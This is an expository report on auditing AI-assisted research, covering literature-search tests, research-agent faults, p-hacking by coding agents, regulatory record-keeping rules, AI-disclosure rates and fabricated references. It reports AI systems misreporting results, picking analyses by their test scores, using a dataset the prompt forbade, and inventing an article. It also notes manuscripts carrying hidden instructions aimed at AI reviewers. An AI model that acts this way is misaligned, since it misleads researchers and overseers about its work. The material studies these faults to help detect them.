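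Counting what a search missed requires a complete list of what it should have found, and such lists are rare. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had such a list from a 2025 review, led by David Schultz, of the literature on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that can bring severe storms to western Europe. The review covers 102 articles that contain the exact phrase "Spanish plume". Four are specifically about it, 14 use it as an integral part of their argument, and 84 mention it only in passing.

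In July and August 2026, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave five tools the same prompt, which asked for as many of these articles as possible. Three were online assistants in "deep research" mode, which do many web searches before writing a report. The other two, Codex and Claude Code, were coding agents, which run on the user's computer and can use its files and browser. The researchers then ran the coding agents again after signing in to the University of Manchester's library.

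| Tool | Articles it reported | Articles it named from the list of 102 | After library login |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | 40 | Not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | 35 | 16 | Not tested |
| Claude Code | 15 | 15 | 79 |
| Claude (web) | 7 | 7 | Not tested |
| All five together | | 57 | |

Gemini reported that 35 articles had passed its screening but named only 16 of them, so nobody can check the other 19.

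Access made a larger difference than the choice of tool. Logging in gave the agents access to the library's subscriptions and also got them past websites that had blocked them, and the test can't separate the two effects. Blocking clearly mattered, though. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's requests, and Claude Code found none of the society's 11 articles before logging in. The site didn't block Codex, which found eight.

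The choice of database mattered too. Web of Science, which searches only titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for "Spanish plume", while Google Scholar, which searches full texts, returned 183. Some older articles in the journal *Weather* are online only as scanned images, so no search for the phrase can find them.

The five tools together found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. A medical review with the same pattern would underrepresent older trials.

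Checking whether a search found the best-known papers can make the search look better than it is, because prominent papers are probably easier to find. Here the tools found three of the four articles specifically about the Spanish plume but only 56% of the full list, though four articles are too few to prove anything.

### Judging what each article contributes

Al Kalbani and colleagues next gave all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google assistant that answers from documents the user uploads. Each tool filled in a database with one row per article, recording how the article used the term, with a supporting quotation and its page number.

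Codex, NotebookLM and Claude Code all recognised the 18 articles that discuss the Spanish plume in substance. But of the 84 articles that mention it only in passing, Codex also classified 66 (79%) as substantial, NotebookLM 65 (77%) and Claude Code 34 (40%). Codex therefore classified 84 articles as substantial, of which only 18 (21%) were.

Checking Codex's quotations would not have exposed this problem, because all 100 appeared word for word on the stated page. Software can confirm that a quotation is real, but someone has to read the article to see that it mentions the term only once. NotebookLM's quotations were less reliable. Seven of its 101 altered the wording, and 52 of the accurate ones weren't on the page it cited.

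The tools then wrote syntheses of the literature, and two experts rated them without knowing which tool had written each one. The experts found the syntheses largely accurate but lacking in insight. One synthesis claimed "absolute consensus", although the prompt had forbidden claims of consensus that the articles didn't demonstrate. Another described the plume as warm, moist air, as several of the articles do, but the original 1968 definition was warm, dry air above a moist layer. A claim-level check would have passed that description because a real source supports it.

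The study covers one topic, with one run and one prompt per task, so the tools' ranking could easily change. The low insight scores may also be partly due to the prompt, which Al Kalbani and colleagues wrote mainly to prevent errors.

### Faults that a finished review would hide

NotebookLM also searched for the articles, but Al Kalbani and colleagues excluded that run. NotebookLM's sources included the public dataset from Schultz's review, which contained the answers, despite an instruction in the prompt not to use it. It also reported an article that doesn't exist, with an identifier that belongs to an unrelated paper.

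Using an earlier review is often sensible, as long as the reader knows about it. Otherwise the reader may think that two lists of papers independently confirm each other, when one was copied from the other and has the same omissions.

| Fault in the test | What a finished review would have shown | Record that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| No tool found 45 of the articles | A reference list with no visible gap | Databases, access rights and blocked websites |
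| Gemini didn't name 19 articles | "35 articles passed screening" | A list of every included article |
| The tools treated passing mentions as substantial | A large literature on the topic | The passage behind each classification |
| NotebookLM used the existing dataset | An apparently independent search | A log of every source it opened |

Misquotations are easier to catch because a reader can open the cited article. In its synthesis, NotebookLM attributed a sentence to a 2024 article, but the sentence comes from a referee's comment on the manuscript. Al Kalbani and colleagues suggest asking for a database as well as a written synthesis, because a script can check every quotation in a database.

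### Four faults in automated research

Assistants that run analyses can go wrong in more ways than those that only review literature. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist, two open-source systems that carry out a machine-learning project and write the paper. The systems' task was to classify rows of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, which the researchers had invented so that neither system could have seen it in training.

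Machine-learning researchers usually divide their data into three parts. They fit a model on the training data, compare versions on the validation data, and use the test data once, at the end. Luo and colleagues looked for four faults:

- Choosing easy benchmarks. When the prompt included the best previous scores, 47.1% of The AI Scientist's choices came from the easiest group of datasets, compared with 18.0% without those scores. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were.
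- Data leakage, where test data influence the model. Neither system peeked at the test data. However, both sometimes used a subset of the data or made up new data without disclosing it in the paper. In one condition, Luo and colleagues had mislabelled 20% of the test data, which limited honest accuracy to about 80%. The AI Scientist reported 100% in two of those runs.
- Misusing metrics. The systems didn't favour flattering measures, but their choices were arbitrary. With one measure listed first in the prompt, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs.
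- Selecting results after the fact. Both systems used test results to decide which experiment to pursue or report.

To test whether systems use test results to choose among versions of a project, Luo and colleagues gave each system five versions, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test results, so that the version with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that ignored the test data would have chosen as before. After the reversal, The AI Scientist chose the originally top-ranked version 31.5% of the time, down from 82%, and the originally bottom-ranked one 49% of the time, up from 0%. Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction, but less. When a system selects a version for its high test score, that score is no longer an independent check.

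Luo and colleagues then measured how well a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect these faults. For each fault, the judge examined 200 projects, half of which contained the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
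| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The judge did little better than guessing when given only the paper. With the logs and code, it found 78.3% of the faults but also flagged 30.0% of the sound projects. If one project in ten were faulty, 1,000 projects would produce about 78 correct alarms and 270 false ones, so only 22% of the alarms would be correct. A journal could use such a judge to choose which projects a person should examine, but not to reject papers.

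The systems and the judge are from 2025, and Luo and colleagues planted some of the faults by hand. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) reports similar results for a 2026 version of the study, with an accuracy of 53.7% with the paper alone and 81.5% with the additional records.

### Newer agents and better records

In *RIDAR*, Siow, Xin and colleagues (2026) ran six combinations of agent software and model on 50 tasks in mathematics and machine learning. One model searched the full record of each run for 14 kinds of violation, from invented citations to tuning a method on the test data, and another checked its findings. The researchers found at least one violation in 299 of the 300 runs and an average of 13.2 per run. Manipulated reporting and inflated contributions accounted for 57.6% of the violations.

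In 60 other runs annotated by human researchers, the method found 83% of the violations, and 87% of its findings matched one of theirs. So false alarms don't explain the high count. But the count doesn't show how serious the violations were, and Siow and colleagues had left some temptations in place, such as test files that agents could open but weren't supposed to use. The result also depends on the checking model. When they replaced GPT-5.6-Sol with GPT-5.6-Luna, the share of violations found fell by 29 percentage points.

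An automated auditor can miss problems even when it has the logs and code. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a test in which auditors with logs caught nearly all planted execution failures but fewer mismatches between paper and code. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), the best models detect 46.7% of real paper-code mismatches.

Organising an assistant's records may help auditors. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test that used 50 claims from each of three research agents, including DiscoveryAgent itself, with equal numbers of errors planted in each set. Automated auditors did better with DiscoveryAgent's structured records than with those of the other two agents, one of which left an unstructured folder of logs, code and figures. The developers tested their own product, so the result needs independent confirmation.

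Omissions are the hardest faults to find in a paper. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and submitted the papers to several models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were deletions of information from the papers. Unreported analysis runs are also omissions, and an auditor can find them only in the logs.

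### The best of 20 runs

Suppose a drug has no effect at all. An agent compares it with a placebo on 20 unrelated outcomes and writes a paper about the strongest result, a fall in blood pressure with p = 0.03. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the drug does nothing, so a coincidence seems unlikely. But the probability that the smallest of 20 independent p-values is 0.03 or lower is

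1 − (1 − 0.03)²⁰ = 0.46.

A reader could see from the log that the result was nearly as likely as a coin landing heads. If the runs overlap, for instance because they test the same outcome with different patients excluded, the probability is below 46% but above 3%.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) warns that a result can look reproducible even though someone chose the configuration because of the result it gave. Rerunning the published code doesn't reveal this choice, because it produces the same p-value.

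Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often agents pick out a significant result when no real effect exists. They simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any of nine outcomes, each measured twice. They asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding" and let them choose the outcome, the participants and the details of the analysis. A single test chosen in advance would be significant (p ≤ 0.05) about 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, GPT-6.1-Sol 88% and GPT-6-Luna 98%.

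The prompt encouraged this behaviour, so the rates may be lower for a neutral question. The analyses themselves were sound. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' code on new data with no effect, it gave a significant result only 4% to 6% of the time. The problem was that the agents chose the analysis after seeing the results.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reports a smaller effect. When two agents were told to look for results that fitted a hypothesis, the share of estimates that significantly supported it rose only from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other. These figures cover all the estimates the agents produced, while Gunsilius and colleagues looked at the one result each agent chose to report. An agent can therefore leave most of its estimates unchanged and still mislead through which result it reports or how it interprets the results.

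### Replaying the agent

An auditor can run an agent again on different data, which is impossible with a human analyst who remembers the first attempt. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the p-value. They draw many random subsets of the data and give each one to a fresh copy of the agent with the original prompt. They then compare two rates:

- a₁ is how often the agent chooses the same analysis when its p-value in the subset is no higher than the one originally reported.
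- a₀ is how often it chooses that analysis in the other subsets.

The corrected value is

p_corrected = p·a₁ / (p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀).

If the results don't influence the agent's choice of analysis, a₁ equals a₀ and the p-value stays the same. Suppose an agent reported p = 0.02, and it chooses the same analysis in 10% of the favourable subsets (a₁) but only 0.3% of the others (a₀). The corrected value is 0.0020 / (0.0020 + 0.0029) = 0.40, which is no evidence of an effect.

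In the simulated trials, the correction reduced GPT-6-Luna's false positives from 98% to 5.1%, using 640 replays per dataset. It also missed more real effects than a test chosen in advance. When the programme increased employment by 6.2 percentage points, the replay test detected the effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 79% for the test chosen in advance. In 19 of the 99 trials without an effect, the agent never chose its original analysis again, so the method produced no estimate.

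The method also requires the original model, prompt and tools, and it assumes that nobody revised the prompt after seeing results. Auditors can check these conditions only if the researcher kept adequate records.

### A minimum package for an AI-run analysis

These studies suggest that a researcher should keep at least six things.

| Item | What to keep | A fault it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | The exact files, a hash of each, and any exclusions | The agent used a subset or made-up data |
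| Code | The code behind every reported number, and earlier versions | The paper describes an analysis that the agent never ran |
| Environment | Model and software versions, settings, and the seeds that control random steps | The result appears only with one version or seed |
| Prompts | Every instruction, including the software's standing ones | The user asked for a "compelling" finding |
| All runs | Every result, including failed and abandoned runs | The paper reports the best of 20 |
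| Human decisions | Who chose or changed something, when, and which results they had seen | A researcher rewrote the prompt until the result was significant |

The items also need to be linked. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that a reviewer be able to click on a sentence and reach the claim, code, command, log and output file behind it. The provenance standards for clinical records can describe such links, and a hash chain can show whether anyone later altered the log.

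An auditor can't tell from a researcher's submitted files alone whether they are complete. A researcher could run an agent 20 times in separate folders and submit only the last run, with a perfect log of it. To check for missing runs, an auditor could compare the files with the model provider's usage records, or with a plan the researcher registered before seeing the data. If the data come from patients, the researcher may have to give auditors supervised access instead of publishing the files.

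An auditor who uses a model to read the package must also treat the files as untrusted. *Review the Code, Not the Story* cites a report of 18 manuscripts with hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI reviewers. A comment in the code could be used to manipulate the auditor's model in the same way.

The package includes more than human researchers usually provide. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that researchers in a 2018 study requested the data and code for 204 papers in *Science* and could reproduce the results of only 26%. But an agent's software can save most of the package automatically, so the extra work is mainly recording human decisions.

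### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, an auditor can sometimes verify a result without knowing how anyone found it. Lean is a programming language in which people or models write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can check every step. Unlike a p-value, a proof is equally good whether a model finds it on the first attempt or the 20th. Checking a proof also takes far less effort than finding it, which is the condition Rasheed and colleagues set for auditability.

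On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A mathematician has to check the others by hand. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. It keeps the earlier versions public so readers can see what changed, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

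OpenAI's release of math results is incomplete as a research record. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent advisory group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind such results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published estimates of the computing power, but not the prompts or the model's name. These omissions don't weaken a proof that Lean has checked, but they matter for claims about the model. For example, The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, but outsiders can't tell how much help a prompt contained without reading it.

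Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so Lean accepts a proof that 2 − 5 = 0. A statement can also be true because it applies to nothing. Every even prime number greater than 2 is divisible by 7, for instance, because no such number exists.

A mathematician has to compare the formal statement, and every definition it uses, with the intended theorem, and check that the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions. This is usually much less to read than the whole proof. Techno-Science adds that formalisation doesn't establish whether a result is new or important.

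Few claims in medicine can be written as proofs that a program such as Lean can check. Lean could verify that a dosing formula follows from assumptions about how the kidneys clear a drug, but testing whether those assumptions hold for real patients requires data.

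## Record-keeping rules for AI in medicines research and scientific publishing

Drug regulators have had rules about the records behind patient data for decades, and a company that uses an AI assistant in a clinical trial still has to follow them. Journals began writing rules about AI in 2023, and these depend mostly on what authors choose to report.

### Five requirements for a record

Regulators expect research data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, a standard known as ALCOA. Suppose a patient in a drug trial develops liver damage, and the company must send regulators a summary of the case. An AI assistant drafts it from the hospital's records, and a company doctor edits and signs it.

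| Word | What it requires | What it means for the case summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record shows who or what created and changed it | The log names the assistant and its version as drafter, and the doctor as editor and signer |
| Legible | People can read the record for as long as the company has to keep it | An inspector can still open the prompt and the draft in ten years |
| Contemporaneous | Someone records the event when it happens | The log has the time of the draft and of each edit |
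| Original | The first record, or a verified copy, survives | The company keeps the unedited draft, and the hospital keeps the test results and notes |
| Accurate | The record matches what happened | The liver values, dates and doses agree with the hospital's records |

For regulatory purposes, an AI assistant can't be the author of a summary, because nobody can hold it responsible. The doctor who signs the summary becomes its author, even if she wrote none of it. The record should still name both, because naming only the doctor hides where the wording came from. If ten employees share one login, the summary isn't properly attributable, even if every word is right.

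Which record counts as the original depends on what the inspector wants to know. The hospital's test results and notes are the original record of the patient's illness, and the summary is only derived from them. The assistant's unedited draft is the original record of what the assistant contributed.

If an AI scribe records a trial visit, the audio is the first record of what the patient said, but many hospitals delete it. The company running the trial should therefore decide in advance whether the audio, the transcript or the signed note is the source record.

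"Legible" here means readable, which is narrower than what an auditor means by it, since a readable log of 40,000 lines can still take days to understand.

### Audit trails under Part 11 and ICH E6(R3)

The US rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, dates from 1997 and covers those that other FDA rules require a company to keep or submit. It would therefore apply to the liver summary but not to a scientist's casual chat with an assistant. It requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record when an operator creates, changes or deletes a record. A change must not hide the earlier entry, and the company must keep the trail for as long as it has to keep the record and make it available to the FDA. An electronic signature must show the signer's name, the time and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship.

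The FDA has said since 2003 that it will use discretion in enforcing Part 11's audit-trail clause, but companies must still meet the record-keeping requirements of other rules. The clause's term "operator entries" also fits a person typing better than an AI agent that updates a database by itself.

ICH E6(R3) is the international guideline on good clinical practice, which regulators and the drug industry finalised in January 2025. It has applied in the EU since July 2025, and the FDA published it that September. It asks for more than Part 11 in some respects:

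- The system documents the first entry and every later change or deletion, with the reason where appropriate.
- It logs who has an account and what each user may do.
- Nobody switches the audit trail off. People may alter it only in rare cases, such as removing a patient's name entered by mistake, and they have to log and justify the alteration.
- A reviewer can interpret the trail.

The effort should be proportionate to the importance of the data. Neither document specifically requires a company to keep prompts, retrieved passages or unedited drafts. If the doctor edits the summary in the assistant's window and pastes it into the trial database, the database's audit trail may start with her finished version. That trail could satisfy an inspector without recording what the assistant wrote.

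### The FDA's framework for credible AI output

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a way to judge whether an AI model's output is credible enough for a particular use. It has seven steps. Suppose a company uses an assistant to search 4,000 reports of side effects for signs of liver damage:

1. Define the question. Does the drug damage the liver?
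2. Define the context of use. The assistant sorts the reports, and doctors read only the ones it flags.
3. Assess the risk, which depends on the model's influence on the decision and the consequences of a wrong decision. Both are high here, because nobody reads the unflagged reports and a missed pattern could endanger patients.
4. Plan the tests. Doctors might read 500 reports without seeing the assistant's verdicts, and the company would set a maximum share of missed cases beforehand.
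5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use. If it isn't, the company could reduce its influence by having doctors read more of the reports, test it more rigorously or stop using it.

Because the tests concern one defined use, they would give an inspector more to check than a general model card would. But neither the tests nor a model card would show why the assistant passed over a particular report.

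The framework also leaves out much of what assistants do. IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug companies, notes that the framework excludes drug discovery and operational uses that don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. One example of an operational use in the FDA's draft is writing a regulatory submission. The liver summary is a borderline case because drafting is normally exempt, but a summary that omits an abnormal result could make the study less reliable.

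In March 2026, FDA's page for the framework still labeled it "draft" and "not for implementation", and even a final version would only be a recommendation. In January 2026, the agency also issued guiding principles for good AI practice in drug development. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* lists these principles separately from the draft.

### Language models in medicines manufacturing

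Annex 22 may become the first section on AI in the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP). The draft was open for public consultation from July to October 2025. According to the text published by PIC/S, an international network of inspectorates, it covers AI in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It applies to static models, which don't keep learning while in use.

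GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the draft advised against any use of generative AI and large language models in critical applications. A factory could use a static image classifier to reject cracked vials, but not a language model to decide whether a production fault should stop a batch from being sold. European Pharmaceutical Review notes that the draft would allow language models in non-critical work, such as drafting training material, with a qualified person responsible for checking the output.

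The draft's reason for the limit is that these models are probabilistic, so the same input can produce different outputs. An inspector can easily test for that. However, consistent answers can still be wrong, and repeatability matters less if a person independently checks each output. According to GMP Publishing, many consultation respondents opposed a categorical ban and preferred risk-based rules. The European Medicines Agency began reassessing the limit and scheduled a workshop on it for 30 June and 1 July 2026.

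As of August 2026, no final version had replaced the draft, according to IntuitionLabs (2026). Until one takes effect, manufacturers have to follow the existing annex on computerised systems, which has no rules specific to AI. Regulators can still act under general rules. For example, an FDA warning letter of April 2026 included a separate section on a manufacturer's improper use of AI, according to Scilife, a software vendor.

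### Journal rules and reporting checklists

Most medical journals follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which expanded its guidance on AI in January 2026. Under ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, authors disclose at submission whether and how they used AI, in the cover letter and, where appropriate, in the paper. They can't list a chatbot as an author, because it can't take responsibility for the work. Failing to disclose may count as misconduct in some circumstances. Under a separate set of ICMJE principles, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, users should name the tool and its purpose.

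Some journals ask for more detail. *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the policy of PJOHNS, a Philippine ear, nose and throat journal, calls for the full prompt used to generate research results, the date and time of the query, and the tool's version.

Three newer sets of guidance apply to research that tests or relies on language models. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 checklist with 19 main items, covers studies of language models in healthcare. CHART, also from 2025, has 12 items for studies of chatbots that give health advice. RAISE gives recommendations for using AI in evidence synthesis, such as systematic reviews. Cochrane and three other evidence synthesis organisations endorsed it in 2025.

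| Guidance | What a reader can check if authors follow it |
|---|---|
| ICMJE | Which tool the authors used and what for |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Which model and data the researchers used, how they designed the prompts and how they scored the output |
| CHART | Which version of the chatbot they tested, when, with which questions, and how they defined a good answer |
| RAISE | Which steps of a review used AI, why the reviewers thought it suitable, and that people remain responsible for the result |

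A study that reports only that "ChatGPT" was right 80% of the time is nearly useless a year later, because readers can't tell which model it tested. Reporting the model details on the CHART checklist prevents this problem. But a completed checklist is the researchers' own description of their study, and checking it requires the prompts, outputs and logs that belong in a research audit package.

### How often authors disclose AI use

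Disclosure is much rarer than AI use. AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, examined 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 BMJ Group journals between April and November 2024, when disclosure was already compulsory. Authors disclosed AI use in only 1,431 (5.7%). The published version, *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026), contrasts this with earlier survey estimates of 28% to 76%. The figures aren't directly comparable, because those surveys asked about researchers' use of AI in general, and a researcher who uses it every week may not have used it for a given paper.

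Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* that AI use was declared in 2.7% of 82,829 submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals. The monthly share rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025.

Disclosures of AI use are even rarer in published papers. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found statements about AI writing assistance in 76 of them, about 0.1%. Around 70% of the 5,114 journals they studied had AI policies.

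To estimate actual use, they compared the adjectives in a large group of abstracts with those typical of human and AI writing:

observed frequency = (1 − α) · human frequency + α · AI frequency

Suppose a word makes up 1 in 10,000 adjectives in human text and 11 in 10,000 in AI text. If its observed frequency is 3 in 10,000, then α, the share of AI text, is 0.2. The method finds the α that best fits all the adjectives together. He and Bu estimated that the ratio of AI use to disclosure was about 40:1 in early 2025, when 0.43% of papers disclosed AI use, so estimated use was around 17%.

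The ratio is rough because the method can't identify individual papers or distinguish light editing from wholesale generation, and some technical or non-native writing resembles AI text. He and Bu also searched only the methods and acknowledgments sections, so they would have missed a disclosure in a cover letter.

Researchers found that AI use grew equally fast in journals with and without AI policies, and they conclude that the policies have largely failed to increase transparency or limit AI use. The equal growth is weak evidence about transparency, because nearly all the policies allow AI and only require authors to disclose it. The disclosure figures are better evidence. Journals with policies published two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use, which is about the same as their share of all the journals. This gives no sign that the policies made authors more open, although the comparison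 is rough because the number of papers per journal varies.

In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial detector, Originality.AI, on 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open*. It flagged 195 as containing more than 10% AI text, and only six of these (3.1%) disclosed AI assistance with the writing. By March 2025 the detector was flagging 11.3% of new articles.

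But the detector had also flagged up to 2.2% of each month's articles before ChatGPT existed. If it wrongly flagged 1% of articles over the whole period, about 73 of the 195 flagged articles would be false alarms. It also missed nine of the 15 articles whose authors had disclosed AI help, though they may have used too little to reach its threshold. The detector makes too many errors for a flag to justify accusing any single author.

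### References to papers that don't exist

A fabricated reference is easier to prove than undisclosed AI use, because anyone can search for the cited paper. A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University audited open-access biomedical papers published from January 2023 to February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes how software looked up each reference's identifier, such as its PubMed number, and compared the record with the citation. If they didn't match, the software searched four databases for the title and counted the reference as fabricated if none had it.

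The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first two months of 2026. The system's precision was 91%, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 references were real. Practical Neurology notes that the researchers didn't measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the system caught.

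The audit probably missed most references to invented articles. It left out references without an identifier, about 28 million of the 126 million in the papers. An invented article has no identifier of its own, so the audit could catch it only if the reference carried another article's identifier or one that did not lead to any article.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, instead searched for the titles of 111 million references from three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. Some real references always fail to match because of misspellings or obscure sources, so Zhao and colleagues used the share of unmatched references before language models became common as a baseline and attributed only the excess to AI. In August 2025 the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, a preprint server for social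 science and law. They estimate that AI accounted for 146,932 unmatched references across the four collections in 2025.

PubMed Central papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample had about 51 references each, so a fabrication rate of 0.27% means about 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. That is about 27 times the 51 per 10,000 that Topaz's team found at the end of 2025. Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate conservative, but it would be too high if authors now cite more real sources that are hard to find. The true figure is probably between the two estimates.

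Neither study proves that AI invented a particular reference. Topaz's team also mentions deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts. But Zhao and colleagues found more unmatched references in papers whose wording suggested AI use.

Peer review seldom removes these references. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the unmatched references remained. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers that Topaz's team identified, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*. Some of the fabricated references had already spread to systematic reviews that inform patient care.

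Topaz's team wants publishers to check every manuscript automatically before peer review. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had verified by hand that 71 were sound and 33 were fabricated or had other problems, such as the wrong authors.

| Tool | Problem references caught | Sound references wrongly flagged |
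|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% (32 of 33) | 51% (36 of 71) |
| CheckIfExist | 94% (31) | 48% (34) |
| Hallucinator | 88% (29) | 39% (28) |
| HalRef | 73% (24) | 75% (53) |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% (18) | 28% (20) |

HalRef flagged sound references as often as bad ones, though its developer designed it for a particular style of computer science paper. At its error rate, RefChecker would wrongly flag about 26 of the references in a paper with 51 sound ones. An editor can use such a tool to decide which references to look up, but rejecting papers only because the tool flagged their references would penalize many careful authors.

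### The case for requiring disclosure anyway

A typical disclosure of AI use gives an auditor very little to examine. Perlis and colleagues' disclosure is better than most. They report using Llama 3.3 on 13 June 2025 to identify categories of declared AI use. But without the prompt and the output, a reader can't check how many declarations the model put in the wrong category.

Disclosures can also be wrong. The unusually detailed statement by He and Bu lists "Claude 3.8 Sonnet", a version that Anthropic never released. This is probably a slip, but it means readers can't tell which model did that part of the work.

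Authors also mostly disclose the uses that matter least to an audit. In the BMJ study, 87% of those who disclosed AI use had improved their writing with it, while 3.4% had used it to search the literature and 3.1% to collect or analyse data. The last two uses matter more because a bad search or analysis can make a finding wrong, which polishing the grammar rarely does. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) similarly draws attention to how model use and human evaluation relate to a paper's claims.

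The main argument for disclosure is about responsibility. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) cites Resnik and Hosseini's view that failing to disclose AI use can distort the scientific record by hiding who did parts of the work. A disclosure rule also lets editors act without relying on an AI detector if an author denies using AI and a saved prompt later proves the denial false.

Disclosing AI use may harm honest authors, however. He and Bu suggest that some don't disclose it because they fear harsher reviews or damage to their reputation. Journals could reduce that fear by exempting language editing and asking for details only when AI affected the search, the data, the analysis or the conclusions. For those uses, they could also require authors to keep the prompts and outputs and produce them on request. An editor who finds a reference to a nonexistent paper could then ask for the records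 of the search that produced it.

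## Whether clinicians and researchers check what they are shown

Links, quotations and warnings prevent errors only if people read them. Few studies have recorded whether they do, and the one with the clearest count studied lay people.

### How often people look at a citation

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* and had each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. The answers were up to three sentences long and came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links, while others got links taken at random from other people's questions. All participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

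Each citation appeared as a number, and Ding and colleagues counted a check when a participant moved the mouse over the number, which revealed the web address. Participants checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations (9.8%), and 42% of participants checked at least once. A web address doesn't show whether the page supports the answer, so some of the participants who checked may still not have read a source.

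Citations raised trust even when they were random, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. But when participants checked a random citation, their average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers without citations. This suggests that people who checked noticed that the citation didn't match the answer and disregarded it. The lower trust could also have another explanation, since people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it.

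Doctors know more about their subject than these participants did and have more at stake, so the 9.8% can't be applied to them. The main experiments with doctors don't provide a comparable figure, because they either required doctors to judge the sources or gave them advice without sources.

The evidence on whether researchers check is indirect. An author can usually find out within a minute that a cited paper doesn't exist. Yet most of the unmatched references that Zhao and colleagues traced from biology preprints remained in the published papers. Some may have been real but hard to find. For the rest, it seems that either no author, reviewer or editor looked them up, or someone did and left them in.

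### How doctors say they verify answers

Super, Bawa and Asan (2026), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, interviewed eight Dutch and seven US primary care physicians between February and June 2025. All of them had used a language model in their practice. They described several ways of verifying an answer:

- comparing it with their own knowledge or gut feeling
- rereading it
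- challenging the model with more questions
- checking the references

One Dutch doctor used Perplexity because it lists its sources, and became suspicious of an answer if it cited a website he considered unreliable. Another doctor had a very ill patient he couldn't diagnose. An AI model suggested a rare disease, which he then confirmed in his guidebook.

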